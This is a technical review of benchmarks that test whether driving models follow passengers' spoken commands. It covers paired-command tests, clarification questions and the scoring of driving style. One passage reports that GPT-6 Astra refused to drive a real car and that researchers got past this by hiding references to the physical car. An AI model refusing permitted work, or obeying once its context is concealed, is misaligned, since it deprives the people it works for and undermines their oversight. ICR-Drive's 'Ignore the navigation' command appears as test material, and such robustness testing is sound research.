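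The traffic in these tests is also limited. LangAuto's hazards, such as a vehicle that brakes suddenly or runs a red light, are scripted. Action Dreaming replays traffic that can't react. CARLA-F has no traffic, so it can test whether a car changes lanes on an empty road, but not whether it can find a gap between other vehicles.

Closed-loop results also vary between runs. Renz and colleagues submitted the same early model to the CARLA leaderboard three times and got driving scores of 6.9, 5.5 and 5.3. Detecting small differences between models therefore requires repeated runs, which add to the time and compute needed for closed-loop testing.

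The most important limitation for passengers may be the choice of commands. A program can easily check which lane a car is in, how fast it is going and which road it took, so the commands cover those things. None of CARLA-F's six kinds of manoeuvre involves finding a particular person or parked car, which was the whole task in Talk2Car. Testing "Park next to the man on the bench" would need a scene with the right man in it and a definition of "next to" that a program could apply.

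### A real car with one written task

DrivingBench avoids synthetic images by using a real Toyota Corolla. Ramabadran and colleagues gave every model the same task in words: drive through the course, stay between the cones and park in the area marked by blue cones. The results therefore can't show whether a different command would have changed the route.

The task required grounding, because the model had to work out which gap between the cones was the lane. Eight of the 11 attempts ended at the first turn, and the researchers attribute this largely to models misjudging which side of a line of cones to drive on. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, treated a cone's colour as a sign of which edge of the lane it marked. It afterwards identified the mistake and wrote that it would ignore the colours, but it ended up in the same place on its next attempt.

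The score is the furthest point the car reached along the course while within four metres of the centre line. With a three-metre limit, GPT-6 Astra's unsuccessful first attempt would have scored 17% instead of 49%. Each model had only one conversation of up to three attempts, so repeating the test could change the ranking.

GPT-6 Astra typically took 4.9 seconds to issue a driving command after its previous action, and Claude Fable 5.1 took 22.2 seconds. The car typically travelled about four metres between the last camera image Astra had seen and the moment its command took effect. Fable's commands more often ran out before it issued the next one, so the car stood still in between. Stopping made turning harder, because the steering responded more slowly from a standstill.

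During development, GPT-6 Astra often refused to drive when its input indicated that the car was real. Telling it that a licensed driver had a foot over the brake only made it refuse earlier. Ramabadran and colleagues removed most references to the physical car from the prompt and the tools' responses, after which every model drove on every attempt.

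## Does the car do something different when the command changes?

A car that turns left when its passenger says "turn left" may have been about to turn left anyway. One way to check is to return the car to the same starting point, give it a different command and see whether it behaves differently. Earlier tests did part of this. Some of doPlan's reversed commands may have been impossible to carry out, and Action Dreaming evaluated planned paths without having a car drive them. Language2Drive, which You and colleagues released in October 2026, has the car drive twice from the same start, each time with a different command that is meant to be feasible.

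### Two runs from one start

Each test runs the model twice in the same scene, changing only the command, for example from "Turn left at this intersection" to "Go straight through this intersection". Both runs begin with the same map, traffic, car position, recent history and random seed. The model receives no destination, route or direction code that would reveal which way to go.

A program checks each run against a rule written for that command. To pass, the car must do everything the command asks, must not satisfy the rule for the opposite command, and must finish before a deadline. It fails if it hits something or leaves the road. In the CARLA scenes, it also fails if it runs a red light.

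To check that both commands in each pair were feasible, You and colleagues had a program with access to hidden information carry out each one. In the 30 pairs set in reconstructed real scenes, the program drove each command with three random seeds and succeeded in all 180 drives. The evidence for the 64 CARLA pairs is less clear. The main text reports successful drives for every pair, but the appendix lists live checks of only 47 targeted cases.

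### Four kinds of task

You and colleagues sort the commands by what they control and for how long. The examples and deadlines here are from CARLA.

| Kind of task | What the car must do | Example of a pair | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic action | Make one local manoeuvre | Turn left, or go straight | 35–120 s |
| Persistent behaviour | Keep to a speed, a lane or a position relative to another vehicle over a whole stretch | Pass the slow truck, or stay behind it | 80–100 s |
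| Scene-grounded navigation | Reach a named road, area or parking space | Park in B204, or park in B205 | 55–200 s |
| Long-horizon program | Follow an order, a condition or an "until" | Visit B208 then F206, or F206 then B208 | 100–260 s |

For "Park in space B204", the car's whole outline must by default be inside the space, with a tolerance of 20 centimetres at the edges. The car must also point within 15 degrees of the correct direction, move at less than 0.2 m/s and stay like that for three seconds. A car that parks perfectly in B205, the space named in the opposite command, scores nothing.

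For persistent behaviours, the car must drive the whole stretch and comply throughout. Otherwise, it could satisfy "stay below this speed" by stopping before the stretch began.

### Individual and paired success

Let s₀ and s₁ be 1 if the car passes on the first and second command of a pair, and 0 if it fails. Averaged over all pairs and wordings, the two main scores are:

individual success = 100 · mean of (s₀ + s₁)/2

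paired success = 100 · mean of (s₀ · s₁)

The paper calls individual success Strict Instruction Success Rate (SISR) and paired success Counterfactual Paired Success (CFPS). If every pair has one command to turn left and one to go straight, a car that always turns left scores 50 on SISR and 0 on CFPS. Earlier benchmarks would have given that car credit for half its commands.

A car that ignores its commands can still complete both commands in some pairs if its choices vary randomly. If it turns left with probability q and otherwise goes straight, it completes both commands with probability q(1 − q), which is at most 25%. You et al. used the same random seed for both runs, but they warn that this doesn't guarantee the same random choices inside every model. So a paired score below 25% doesn't by itself prove that a model uses its commands.

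### Results in simulation

The CARLA test has 64 pairs, each in three wordings, so every model drives 384 times and has 192 chances to complete a pair.

| Model | Individual success | Paired success | Successful runs (of 384) | Completed pairs (of 192) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMDrive | 12.24% | 0% | 47 | 0 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 8.07% | 1.04% | 31 | 2 |
| SimLingo | 7.81% | 1.04% | 30 | 2 |
| Qwen-Drive-1.0-4B | 1.82% | 0% | 7 | 0 |
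| OneVL | 0.52% | 0% | 2 | 0 |
| Impromptu-VLA | 0.26% | 0% | 1 | 0 |

These models failed at most of what they were asked to do, whichever command they received. Their training may be part of the reason. According to the paper, OneVL was trained on NAVSIM and Qwen-Drive on WOD-E2E, and the only driving commands in either dataset are left, right and straight on.

Long-horizon programs were hardest. The six models passed only seven of 576 runs, and in all seven the command was to keep doing something until an event occurred. Commands that set an order, gave a fallback or told the car to return to a remembered place failed in all 504 runs.

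You et al. also report scores under looser rules, which may let a car pass a parking command without ever stopping. Under these rules, SimLingo's individual success rises to 48.7% and its paired success to 35.9%. However, the same drive can sometimes pass for both a command and its opposite, so the higher paired score is weak evidence that the command changed what the car did.

Changing the wording often changed the result. No model completed both commands of a pair in all three wordings. SimLingo passed 15 of the 128 commands in at least one wording but six in all three, and Alpamayo 1.5 passed 16 in at least one and four in all three. LMDrive was much more consistent, passing 14 of its 17 in every wording.

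Not all of this can be blamed on the wording. At one junction, SimLingo passed "Turn left at this intersection" and failed "Take the left turn at the junction". It met the looser rule for turning left both times, but the second run failed on safety. You et al. ran each wording with only one seed, so ordinary variation between runs could have caused the difference.

### Safe driving without paired success

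The other closed-loop test uses 30 pairs from 23 real road scenes, reconstructed in 3D. Each model drives for 1.7 seconds, receives a command and then has 5.3 to 12.1 seconds to carry it out.

Alpamayo 1.5 drove all 60 runs without a collision or leaving the road, for a safety score of 100%. Its driving score was 97.17 out of 100, but it carried out only 11.67% of the commands and completed no pairs. Alpamayo 2 Super carried out the most commands, 13.33%, and also completed no pairs. SimLingo was the only one of the eight models to complete a pair. It completed just one, and it was safe in only 68.33% of its runs.

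The driving score can be this high because it measures how far the car gets along the reference path for its command, and any position within five metres of that path counts, which is more than the width of a lane. In one scene, the commands were to keep the current lane or move to the lane on the left. Alpamayo 1.5 scored 100 for driving under both commands, although it never completed the lane change.

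Many of these commands also demand very precise driving. Twenty-one of the 30 pairs are about speed, and in one of them the required ranges are 19.25–20.75 km/h and 21.25–22.75 km/h. A car that slowed down when asked, but by slightly too much, would fail. The pair that SimLingo completed had wider ranges, 3–7 and 8–12 km/h.

The Alpamayo models missed by more than small amounts, and Alpamayo 1.5 drove almost the same way whichever command it received. Its two runs typically differed by 0.21 km/h across the speed pairs and by 15 centimetres in position across all 30 pairs, compared with 3.51 km/h and 2.61 metres for SimLingo. Even for the narrow ranges above, two correct runs would differ by about 2 km/h.

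### Could chance explain the 93.2%?

The six models in the CARLA test had 118 successful runs. In 110 of these (93.2%), the model failed when given the opposite command. You et al. report this as a main result and describe it as a model repeatedly executing one preferred behaviour.

The figure needs a comparison with chance, and the calculations below are not from the paper. Suppose a model tries to follow every command but succeeds with probability p, and its success on one command has no bearing on the other. It completes a pair with probability p². Among its successes, the share without a successful partner is:

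1 − p²/p = 1 − p

If a model's individual success rate is 8%, about that of SimLingo and Alpamayo 1.5, then 92% of its successes are one-sided. A model that fails most of its commands will have a high percentage of one-sided successes whether or not it prefers one behaviour.

If successes within a pair were independent, the six models' individual success rates would give about 5.4 completed pairs in total, and 90.9% of successes would be one-sided. The models completed four pairs, and 93.2% of their successes were one-sided. That is close to the rate expected from independent successes, so it isn't good evidence of habit.

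LMDrive's result looks more suspicious, because its 47 successes would give 192 × (47/384)² = 2.9 completed pairs by chance, and it completed none. But those successes came from only 17 commands, most of which it passed in all three wordings, so they are closer to 17 independent results than to 47. If the 17 successful commands were distributed randomly among the 128, there would be a 29% chance that no two belonged to the same pair.

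Differences in difficulty can also raise or lower the expected number of completed pairs. If some scenes are easy and others nearly impossible, successes should cluster in the easy scenes and produce more pairs. Using LMDrive's success rate for each of the four kinds of task raises the expected number from 2.9 to 3.8. But one command in a pair may be much easier than its opposite. A model that can keep its lane but can't change lanes will never complete a lane pair, even if it understands both commands.

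### A clearer result on recorded scenes

Language2Drive also has an open-loop extension, in which models plan a path from recorded images under each command. Of the 241 pairs in the part built on WOD-E2E, 165 involve a choice between two speeds and 76 a choice between stopping and driving on. Individual success rates are much higher here, so the same calculation is more informative.

| Model | Test | Individual success | Pairs expected by chance | Pairs completed |
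|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMDrive | CARLA | 12.24% | 2.9 of 192 | 0 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | CARLA | 8.07% | 1.3 of 192 | 2 |
| SimLingo | CARLA | 7.81% | 1.2 of 192 | 2 |
| DriveMA-2B | WOD-E2E | 38.38% | 35.5 of 241 | 3 |
| Qwen-Drive, reinforcement learning | WOD-E2E | 35.06% | 29.6 of 241 | 0 |
| Fast-dDrive | WOD-E2E | 34.85% | 29.3 of 241 | 0 |
| Qwen-Drive, supervised | WOD-E2E | 34.44% | 28.6 of 241 | 0 |

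Chance can't explain a fall from about 30 pairs to zero. The models regularly satisfied one command and almost never the other. This could still be because one command is harder than the other. The stopping rule in particular requires the car to end within two metres of a hidden target, so a model that stopped a little early would fail.

The planned paths make it unlikely that the models tried to stop but misjudged the place. On a larger set of 441 pairs from the same recordings, the reference paths for the two commands were 3.96 metres apart on average, but each model's two paths were only 0.18 to 0.36 metres apart. A model that had tried to stop in the wrong place would have moved its path by far more than that.

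The extension's results on other datasets are less informative. No model completed any of the 38 NAVSIM pairs, but the individual success rate was at most 8.6%, so chance would have produced almost none. OpenDriveVLA-0.5B completed two of the 60 nuScenes pairs, and three other models completed none.

### Telling habit from general failure

In CARLA, Alpamayo 1.5 overtook a slow vehicle when told to overtake and followed it when told to follow. In a similar scene, it was told to stay behind a slow truck but overtook it, and its written output described completing the pass. In the car park, it drove more than 160 metres after each command to park in B204 or B205, and parked in neither space. It could have overtaken the truck by default, but that probably doesn't explain the parking failures, because the car had no default behaviour that satisfied either command.

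Recording what the car did when it failed would be a simple way to distinguish habit from poor general driving ability. Language2Drive already checks each run against the rule for the opposite command. For LMDrive's 47 one-sided successes, You and colleagues could count how often the car repeated the same behaviour when given the other command. A high count would point to habit. If most of those runs ended in a collision or a standstill instead, the problem would be general driving ability.

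*When Vision Overrides Language* (2026) introduces a similar test for robot arms, the LIBERO-CF benchmark, which keeps familiar arrangements of objects but asks for a different feasible task. It records whether the gripper touches the object named in the command, even if the robot then fails the task. It also counts how often the robot falls back on the behaviour it learned for that arrangement.

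Another useful control is to give no command. If the car turns left without being told to, its success on "turn left" is weak evidence that it follows commands. *Instructions Before Actions* includes this control in a test at real junctions. It freezes the camera images and the car's recent motion at 15, 5 and 0 metres before the stop line, then asks the model for every legal manoeuvre, and once for a plan with no command. It reports how often the plan matches a commanded manoeuvre that the driver didn't make and, separately, how much the command improves on the plan without one. A left turn that the model would have planned anyway can raise the first figure but not the second.

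*Cartender* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) combines several of these controls. It compares a model's plans on otherwise identical inputs, recorded or simulated, when the researchers remove the command, replace it with one from another scene, or swap in a different feasible command for the same scene. Two of its authors also worked on Language2Drive, so it isn't an independent replication, though it uses a different test.

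| Model | Error with the original command | Change in the path when the command is removed | Paired success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Drive | 1.413 m | 0.064 m | 21.13% |
| SimLingo | 0.842 m | 2.511 m | 50.00% |
| LMDrive | 0.203 m | 0.178 m | 3.20% |

Each model ran with its own data and inputs, so the rows aren't a ranking. LMDrive had the smallest error and by far the lowest paired success. Giving it commands from other scenes raised its error measure by only 0.011. Removing the command shifted its path by 0.178 metres, almost as much as its normal error. So LMDrive reacted to losing the command, but apparently not much to the command's content.

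SimLingo clearly used its commands, but it failed at least one of the two commands in half of the pairs, so its problem is better described as incomplete control than as habit. Its 50% is far above the 1.04% it scored in Language2Drive's CARLA test, where it had to drive the whole manoeuvre, often on unfamiliar maps, and meet much stricter rules.

Qwen-Drive's figures are harder to reconcile. Removing the command hardly changed its path, but it completed a fifth of the pairs. The two measurements may come from different scenes. Chen and colleagues also added the command input to this model, so the result may reflect that addition as much as the model.

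Finally, they tested a model that received no command. It satisfied 20.37% of the requests but completed no pairs, because its path never changed. That 20.37% is a baseline for the test, since a model can reach it without using language.

Repeating each run with the same command would show how much a model's driving varies without any change in wording. You et al. tested repeated, empty and shuffled commands on two versions of SimLingo, but only for three pairs, which is too few to settle the question for the whole benchmark.

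### The same problem without language

Models that don't read sentences can also ignore commands. In *Closing the Navigation Compliance Gap in End-to-end Autonomous Driving*, Wu, Steiner and colleagues (2025) tested planners that receive only one of three fixed codes, for left, straight or right. These planners have no wording to interpret and no object to find.

The NavControl dataset takes junctions from NAVSIM and adds every direction the road layout allows, including those the human driver didn't take. It covers 14,918 scenes and 34,268 combinations of scene and direction. The test set has 1,512 scenes and 3,531 combinations. Each junction must have at least two possible directions, and the car must be due to reach it within two seconds because the planned path covers only the next four seconds.

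The main measure, navigation compliance (NAVI), is the share of paths whose last point lies on the commanded route. A planner that always followed the human driver's original direction would score about 43%, since 1,512 of the 3,531 commands are the original ones. A path that stops before the junction would probably count as compliant with any command, because all the routes share the approach road. Wu and colleagues partly address this with a second measure, which multiplies compliance by each path's NAVSIM driving score. That score includes progress, so stopping early lowers it.

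Each planner was trained first on ordinary NAVSIM data, and then on a version that also included NavControl's training scenes.

| Planner | Compliance, ordinary training | Compliance, with alternatives | Driving score, ordinary training | Driving score, with alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSR | 62.8% | 70.2% | 68.8 | 61.8 |
| Transfuser | 67.5% | 81.5% | 83.4 | 72.6 |
| Hydra-MDP | 69.6% | 74.8% | 91.4 | 88.3 |
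| NaviHydra | 73.9% | 87.6% | 91.4 | 88.0 |

Hydra-MDP, which chooses among thousands of candidate paths, had a driving score of 91.4 but failed to follow 30.4% of the commands. Those commands include the original ones, which are usually easy. NaviHydra, Wu and colleagues' planner, followed about 98% of commands on NAVSIM's ordinary test scenes. If Hydra-MDP did equally well on the original commands at these junctions, it followed only about half of the alternatives.

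NaviHydra's training data shows the same junction with different commands, each with a suitable path, so the planner can't learn to choose a direction from the scene alone. The planner also learns to predict whether each candidate path ends on the commanded route, and uses that prediction to help choose a path. Without this component, its compliance was 64.8% instead of 87.6%.

The extra data improved compliance for all four planners but lowered their driving scores. Wu and colleagues attribute the drop to junctions being harder to drive than straight roads. The trade seems worthwhile for NaviHydra, which lost 3.4 points of driving score and gained 13.7 points of compliance. Transfuser's driving score fell by almost 11 points. SSR's combined measure of compliance and driving fell slightly, from 49.9 to 48.6.

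Training on alternatives also helps models that take free-form commands, although the data is harder to produce because nobody drove the alternative paths. Chen and colleagues had a vision-language model propose different ways of driving each recorded scene, with a command for each. They then used fixed rules to turn the proposals into smooth paths and reject those that were physically implausible or uncomfortable, which left 8,974 of 14,412. The rules don't guarantee that the remaining paths are free of collisions.

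They then compared models built on the same base, using 200 pairs of commands reviewed for feasibility. The model trained only on recorded drives and their matching commands completed 23.67% of the pairs. Adding the alternative paths raised this to 39.50%, with the same training method and budget. Their full system, which also learns how far to trust a command in a given scene and receives rewards for following it, reached 57.00%. Much of the failure to follow commands therefore seems to come from showing models only one command per scene, although even the full system failed at least one command in 43% of the pairs.

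## How are ambiguous and reworded commands handled?

Few driving benchmarks test how a car handles changes in a command's wording, and most remove ambiguous commands before testing begins. A car should respond to "take a left" as it does to "turn left", but differently to "go straight". "Make a turn" is ambiguous because it leaves the direction open.

### Three different problems

Suppose a passenger says "pick up that person" and two people are standing at the kerb. If nothing else in the command or the scene indicates which one the passenger means, the car should ask, because a short delay is better than letting in a stranger.

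"Make a turn up ahead" leaves out the direction. The car should choose one itself if the context makes it clear, for example if the road only turns left or the passenger's destination is to the left. It needs to ask only if both turns are open and nothing else indicates which to take.

"Proceed ahead and make a left turn" and "Just up ahead, take a left" are the same request in different words, so the car should behave the same way for both, apart from the small differences that occur between any two drives. Words like "gently" are vague in another way, since they describe how to drive rather than where to go.

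### A car that asks which object the passenger meant

Deruyttere, Milewski and Moens (2021), in *Giving Commands to a Self-Driving Car*, built the Uncertainty Resolving System (URS) for Talk2Car commands. It works in four steps:

1. A detector proposes objects in the camera image.
2. A grounding model, the one from *Cosine meets Softmax*, scores how well each object matches the command and turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one.
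3. URS decides whether the model is certain. If so, the car goes ahead with the most probable object.
4. If not, URS shows the likely objects as boxes on a touch screen for the passenger to choose from. It can also ask a question, such as "Do you mean the person with black dress, or the person with blue shirt?"

The researchers tried several ways of doing the third step. The simplest is to keep every object whose probability is above a threshold and, if more than one remains, ask which one was meant. If three people have probabilities of 0.48, 0.45 and 0.07 and the threshold is 0.2, the car asks about the first two. But neural networks are often overconfident, so a model may give 0.95 to the wrong person.

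Voting among four or five copies of the grounding model, each trained from a different random starting point, worked better. Each copy votes for its most probable object. If the vote is unanimous, URS treats the prediction as certain. Otherwise, every object with a vote becomes a candidate. One version also predicts from the command what class of object the passenger means, such as a car or a pedestrian, and discards candidates of other classes.

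The paper's validation results make it possible to work out how often URS asks.

| Outcome, as a share of all commands | Four models | Five models, with class filter |
|---|---|---|
| Doesn't ask, right object | 45.7% | 49.7% |
| Doesn't ask, wrong object | 10.5% | 9.3% |
| Asks, and the right object is an option | 32.3% | 28.7% |
| Asks, but the right object isn't an option | 11.5% | 12.3% |

URS therefore asks about more than 40% of commands. Probably far fewer are ambiguous, since two reviewers approved every Talk2Car command. The votes measure the models' uncertainty, which can come from poor vision as well as unclear wording. For example, URS could not determine whether "change lanes and get behind the white car" referred to a white car or a yellow one, even though the command was clear.

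### What the 12.6% gain means

URS improves object-finding by 9 percentage points across all commands. The 12.6% improvement given in the paper's abstract is only for scenes with several objects of the same class. The gain is 12.1 points for distant objects, 7.8 for long commands and 5.9 for short ones.

No passenger answered questions in this test. Deruyttere and colleagues assumed that the passenger would always pick the right object if it was among the options, so the gain depends on nobody misreading the screen or touching the wrong box. On the other hand, a real passenger could say "neither" when the right object was missing, which would at least stop the car from going to the wrong place, but the score doesn't count that.

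Some of the gain doesn't depend on asking the passenger, since an ensemble of five models was right about 70% of the time without asking anything, compared with 68.6% for the best single model. The 9-point gain may also compare results on two different sets of commands, because the paper reports about 78% for URS on the validation set and 68.6% for the single model on the test set.

The researchers had workers judge the questions by looking at an image with the referred object marked and deciding whether each description URS had generated for the candidates matched that object. With the five-model version, workers were right 77% of the time with descriptions from the best generator and 65% to 69% of the time with those from two older ones.

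However, the best generator gave every candidate the same description in 37% of images, compared with 10% to 12% for the older generators. The passenger would hear something like "Do you mean the first truck on the right or the first truck on the right?" The researchers consider this more acceptable than describing the wrong object, but the spoken question doesn't distinguish the trucks, so the passenger would have to use the touch screen.

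### The cost of asking too often

URS could reach 93.17% accuracy if it offered more than five candidates. Deruyttere and colleagues rejected those versions because so many options would overwhelm the passenger. The accuracy score does not penalise asking, so a car that showed the passenger almost everything in sight would score higher.

A question is worth asking if the chance of a wrong guess, multiplied by the harm it would cause, is greater than the burden of asking. URS asks 41 to 44 questions per 100 commands and gets about nine more commands right, which is between four and five questions for each extra success. That seems worthwhile for picking up the right person but not for choosing which car to overtake.

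Asking the passenger a question also takes time. URS takes about 0.3 seconds to produce its question, and if the passenger needs three more seconds to answer, a car at 50 km/h will have travelled over 40 metres and may have passed the parking space in question.

At the other extreme, the system in *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* (2026) rephrases every request and asks the passenger to confirm it before acting. It accepts only three commands: drive faster, drive more carefully and stop. Confirming "drive faster" is reasonable, but a passenger who says "stop" may not have time to confirm it.

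### ICR-Drive's four kinds of changed command

In April 2026, Hamid, Cui and Liang (2026), in *ICR-Drive*, tested what happens to a car's driving when only the wording of its commands changes. Starting from LangAuto commands such as "Proceed ahead and make a left turn", they created four families of variants:

- **Paraphrase** keeps the meaning: "Just up ahead, take a left."
- **Ambiguity** removes a direction, distance or time: "Make a turn up ahead."
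- **Noise** adds typing errors or changes the capitals and punctuation: "turm left at the junciton."
- **Misleading** contradicts the original: "Ignore the navigation and turn right."

Fixed templates produced eight variants per family for each route, 32 in all. The researchers kept the map, weather, traffic density and random seed the same for every run on a route. They tested the released versions of LMDrive and BEVDriver, a similar model that first combines its camera and lidar data into a top-down map. They then repeated the experiment with variants written by GPT-4o.

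The table shows the original driving scores and the change for each family. The short routes are LangAuto-Tiny and the long ones are the full LangAuto track.

| Commands | Written by | LMDrive, short | BEVDriver, short | LMDrive, long | BEVDriver, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original (score) | LangAuto | 70.40 | 70.20 | 35.63 | 48.90 |
| Paraphrase | Templates | −14.94 | −8.98 | +5.11 | −5.59 |
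| Paraphrase | GPT-4o | −17.36 | −8.89 | +7.98 | −7.65 |
| Ambiguity | Templates | −15.18 | −9.76 | −7.10 | −17.65 |
| Ambiguity | GPT-4o | −33.77 | −9.62 | −6.12 | −14.57 |
| Noise | Templates | −14.37 | −0.53 | +9.44 | −6.12 |
| Noise | GPT-4o | −15.19 | −1.96 | −5.04 | −2.72 |
| Misleading | Templates | −33.64 | −32.50 | −4.40 | −14.25 |
| Misleading | GPT-4o | −27.41 | −12.78 | −7.87 | −20.05 |

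On the short routes, harmless rewording lowered LMDrive's score by about 15 points, mostly because the model completed less of each route. With template paraphrases, it completed 60% on average instead of 75%. These routes have about five commands each, so if failures build up at a constant rate, the chance of failing after each command rose from about 10% to 17%. A modest sensitivity to wording can therefore cause a large drop in route completion.

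LMDrive's results on the long routes are odd. Typing errors generated from templates improved its score by 9.44 points, while those generated by GPT-4o lowered it by 5.04. Hamid and colleagues suggest that on hard routes, where the model often fails anyway, a new wording occasionally works better by chance. Ordinary variation between runs, even with a fixed random seed, could also explain some of the difference.

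### What the drop in driving score measures

ICR-Drive uses LangAuto's driving score, which is based on route completion and infractions. It doesn't check whether the car carried out each command, and You et al. list it as lacking this check in their comparison of benchmarks. Language2Drive judges the car by the same manoeuvre rule for all three wordings of a command.

For paraphrases and typing errors, the driving score is a usable substitute because the car should still follow the original route, so a perfect model's score would not drop.

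Even a perfect model could lose much of its score on ambiguous commands. If the command is "make a turn up ahead" and the junction is open on both sides, a car that turns right has obeyed, but if the route goes left, its run ends. Stopping to ask would not help, because nobody would answer. The wording often no longer conveys the original goal, although Hamid and colleagues describe these commands as preserving it. They had to exempt ambiguous commands from their automatic check that the intended manoeuvre was still recognisable.

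The misleading family has a more serious flaw. As the paper describes it, "Ignore the navigation and turn right" replaces the original command to turn left, and LangAuto gives the car no other directions, so the model never receives the command it is supposed to follow. A car that obeyed the command it did receive would turn right and lose most of its score. The 33-point drops on the short routes may therefore partly reflect models following their instructions.

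A test of whether a car resists being misled would have to give it both commands and make clear which one has authority. LangAuto's own misleading commands come closer to this because they last only one or two seconds in a drive with otherwise correct directions.

The infraction score doesn't show whether LMDrive refused misleading commands. With GPT-4o's misleading commands, the score rose slightly on the short routes, which the researchers take as a sign that LMDrive avoided the conflicting manoeuvres. But a legal right turn isn't an infraction, so the score would be the same whether the car refused or obeyed a command to make one.

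Infraction scores can also improve because the car drives less. When the templates made commands ambiguous on the long routes, BEVDriver's infraction score rose from 0.820 to 0.949, where 1 means no infractions, while the share of the route it completed fell from 60% to 32%. Hamid and colleagues recommend using route completion and the worst drop in driving score instead of infraction scores. In their tests, runs with ambiguous commands mostly ended because the car left the route, while runs with typing errors more often ended because it got stuck or ran out of time.

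### How datasets avoid ambiguity

Most datasets are designed to give each command one correct interpretation. Talk2Car limits each command to one referred object, and it uses reviewers, as does LaMPilot-Bench. For Language2Drive, human reviewers checked that a model's camera images, recent history and other shared information were enough to identify the named parking spaces and roads and to work out what "next road segment" meant.

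This is sensible for testing whether a car can carry out a clear command. If the reviewers themselves couldn't tell which space the passenger meant, a failed parking attempt would be little evidence of the model's ability. But nobody reviews passengers' commands in real use, and a benchmark without ambiguous commands can't test whether a car asks for clarification when it should. Some commands also remain ambiguous after the checks. Talk2Car-Destination's annotators, for example, chose different destinations for the same command.

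### Giving credit for a good question

Suppose a test has 100 commands to pick someone up. In 50 scenes only one person fits the words, and in the other 50 two people are equally likely to be the one meant. The cars below make no mistakes except those caused by this ambiguity, and the passenger always answers correctly.

| Car | A question counts as a failure | Success after the answer | Success, minus 0.1 per question |
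|---|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 75 | 75 | 75 |
| Always asks | 0 | 100 | 90 |
| Asks only when two people fit | 50 | 100 | 95 |

Scoring rules like Talk2Car's require an immediate answer, so they rank a car that guesses above one that asks a necessary question. Scoring only the final result doesn't penalize needless questions. Adding a small penalty for each question ranks the cars sensibly, although someone has to choose its size.

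No driving benchmark published by late 2026 seems to score both a clarifying question and the manoeuvre that follows. The closest is *CAR-bench* (Kirmayr, Stappen and André, 2026), which tests an in-car assistant on tasks such as navigation, charging and climate control. In 50 of its tasks the request is ambiguous, and a language model plays the user. If a user wants to go to Paris and several routes exist, the assistant should ask which one, unless the user's stored preferences already include "always the fastest". It fails if it acts too soon and gets the wrong result, or if it asks for something it could have looked up.

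GPT-5 solved 68% of these tasks at least once in three attempts but only 36% in all three. The best model, GPT-5.2, solved 42% in all three. About 90% of the GPT-5 failures that the researchers analysed came from acting too soon. These models date from 2025, so current ones may do much better.

*From Intent to Action* (Afroze, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on 202 written voice commands to a car, 20 of which called for clarification. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview missed one of the 20, and the small model Llama 3.2 3B missed 14. The models only had to choose the label "clarify" from seven options, so the test doesn't measure whether they could ask a useful question.

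A driving benchmark could borrow methods from research on other kinds of AI assistant. *AgentAbstain* (2026) pairs ambiguous tasks with versions in which the assistant should act. Similarly, a driving benchmark could give a command that refers to one person in a scene with two people, where it is ambiguous, and again with one of them removed. A car that always asked for clarification would fail half of these tests.

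The simulated passenger would also need rules for answering. In *ClarEval* (2026), a test for coding assistants, the simulated user gives no specific answer to generic questions such as "Can you provide more details?" *HumanAgencyBench* (2025) deducts 4 of 10 points if the assistant's questions miss the most important unknown. In the pick-up example, "the one in the blue shirt?" would earn full credit, but "where would you like to sit?" would not.

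Deciding in which scenes a car should ask for clarification is harder than finding ambiguous words in a command. *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025) compared people with language models in a block-building task and found no strong link between ambiguous wording and people's questions. People more often asked about details the task required, such as which way a block should face. A driving benchmark could show drivers the scene and the command and record whether they would ask a question, rather than labelling the command alone.

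The benchmark would then have to let the car keep driving while it waits for the answer, and check that the car stays safe and carries out the clarified command. *One More Turn, Less Regret* (2026) notes that early benchmarks for clarifying questions mostly evaluated the question at a single step.

Mistakes by the simulated passenger can also distort the results. When Kirmayr and colleagues ran GPT-5 five times on each of 50 ambiguous tasks, the simulated passenger made errors in only 7 of the 250 runs. But those errors alone kept GPT-5 from succeeding in all five runs on 4 of the tasks, which lowered the share of tasks it completed every time by 8 percentage points.

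## Can a command about driving style be scored?

A benchmark can score a command such as "drive more gently", but only after its makers define "gently" in measurable terms. The same drive can pass under one sensible definition and fail under another.

### What "more gently" leaves open

Gentle driving could mean less acceleration, less jerk (how abruptly the acceleration changes), a longer gap to the car in front or a lower speed. Even a benchmark that measures only acceleration could use either the highest value or the average.

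Suppose a car is travelling at 10 m/s (36 km/h), 100 metres from a light that will stay red for another 20 seconds. By default, it keeps its speed for eight seconds and then brakes firmly. After the command "drive more gently", it never brakes or accelerates harder than 1 m/s², but it slows to 5 m/s, speeds up to 8 m/s and then slows to a stop. The last row of the table adds a car that brakes softly and only once.

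| Drive | Highest acceleration or braking | Average over 20 s | Average while moving | Time to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default, one firm brake | 2.5 m/s² | 0.50 m/s² | 0.83 m/s² | 12 s |
| Soft but uneven | 1.0 m/s² | 0.80 m/s² | 0.94 m/s² | 17 s |
| One soft brake | 1.0 m/s² | 0.50 m/s² | 0.67 m/s² | 15 s |

The uneven drive is gentler than the default when scored by its highest value, but rougher when scored by its average. A passenger holding a hot drink might find it gentler, while one who gets carsick might find it rougher.

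The result also depends on the interval used for the average. Over the full 20 seconds, the single soft brake ties with the default because both cars lose 10 m/s. It scores as gentler only if the average excludes the time spent standing still. *Comfort by Construction* (2026) similarly restricts the interval. It measures how often a car exceeds limits on acceleration and jerk only over the steps when the car is driving, because including the time after it reaches its goal would reward it for finishing early.

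The benchmark also needs a baseline for comparison. "More gently" suggests the car's own default, but a benchmark could use average human driving or the passenger's own habits. *Drive My Way* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) adapted a driving model to individual drivers' profiles. In emergency-braking scenes, a command to drive aggressively raised the average speed for one profile from 16.6 to 17.9 km/h. For another profile, the car averaged 29.0 km/h with no command. The car with the first profile obeyed if the baseline is its own default, but it was still slower than the car with the second profile.

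Finally, benchmark designers have to decide how much extra time gentle driving may take, because a car can drive smoothly by hardly moving. Wang and colleagues' model averaged 47.4 seconds per route when told to drive conservatively and 26.9 seconds when told to drive aggressively. Its average speed was only 20% lower in the conservative runs, which would not normally add that much time. Long waits on a few routes could explain the difference. So could collisions in the aggressive runs, because the researchers stopped a run as soon as the car hit something.

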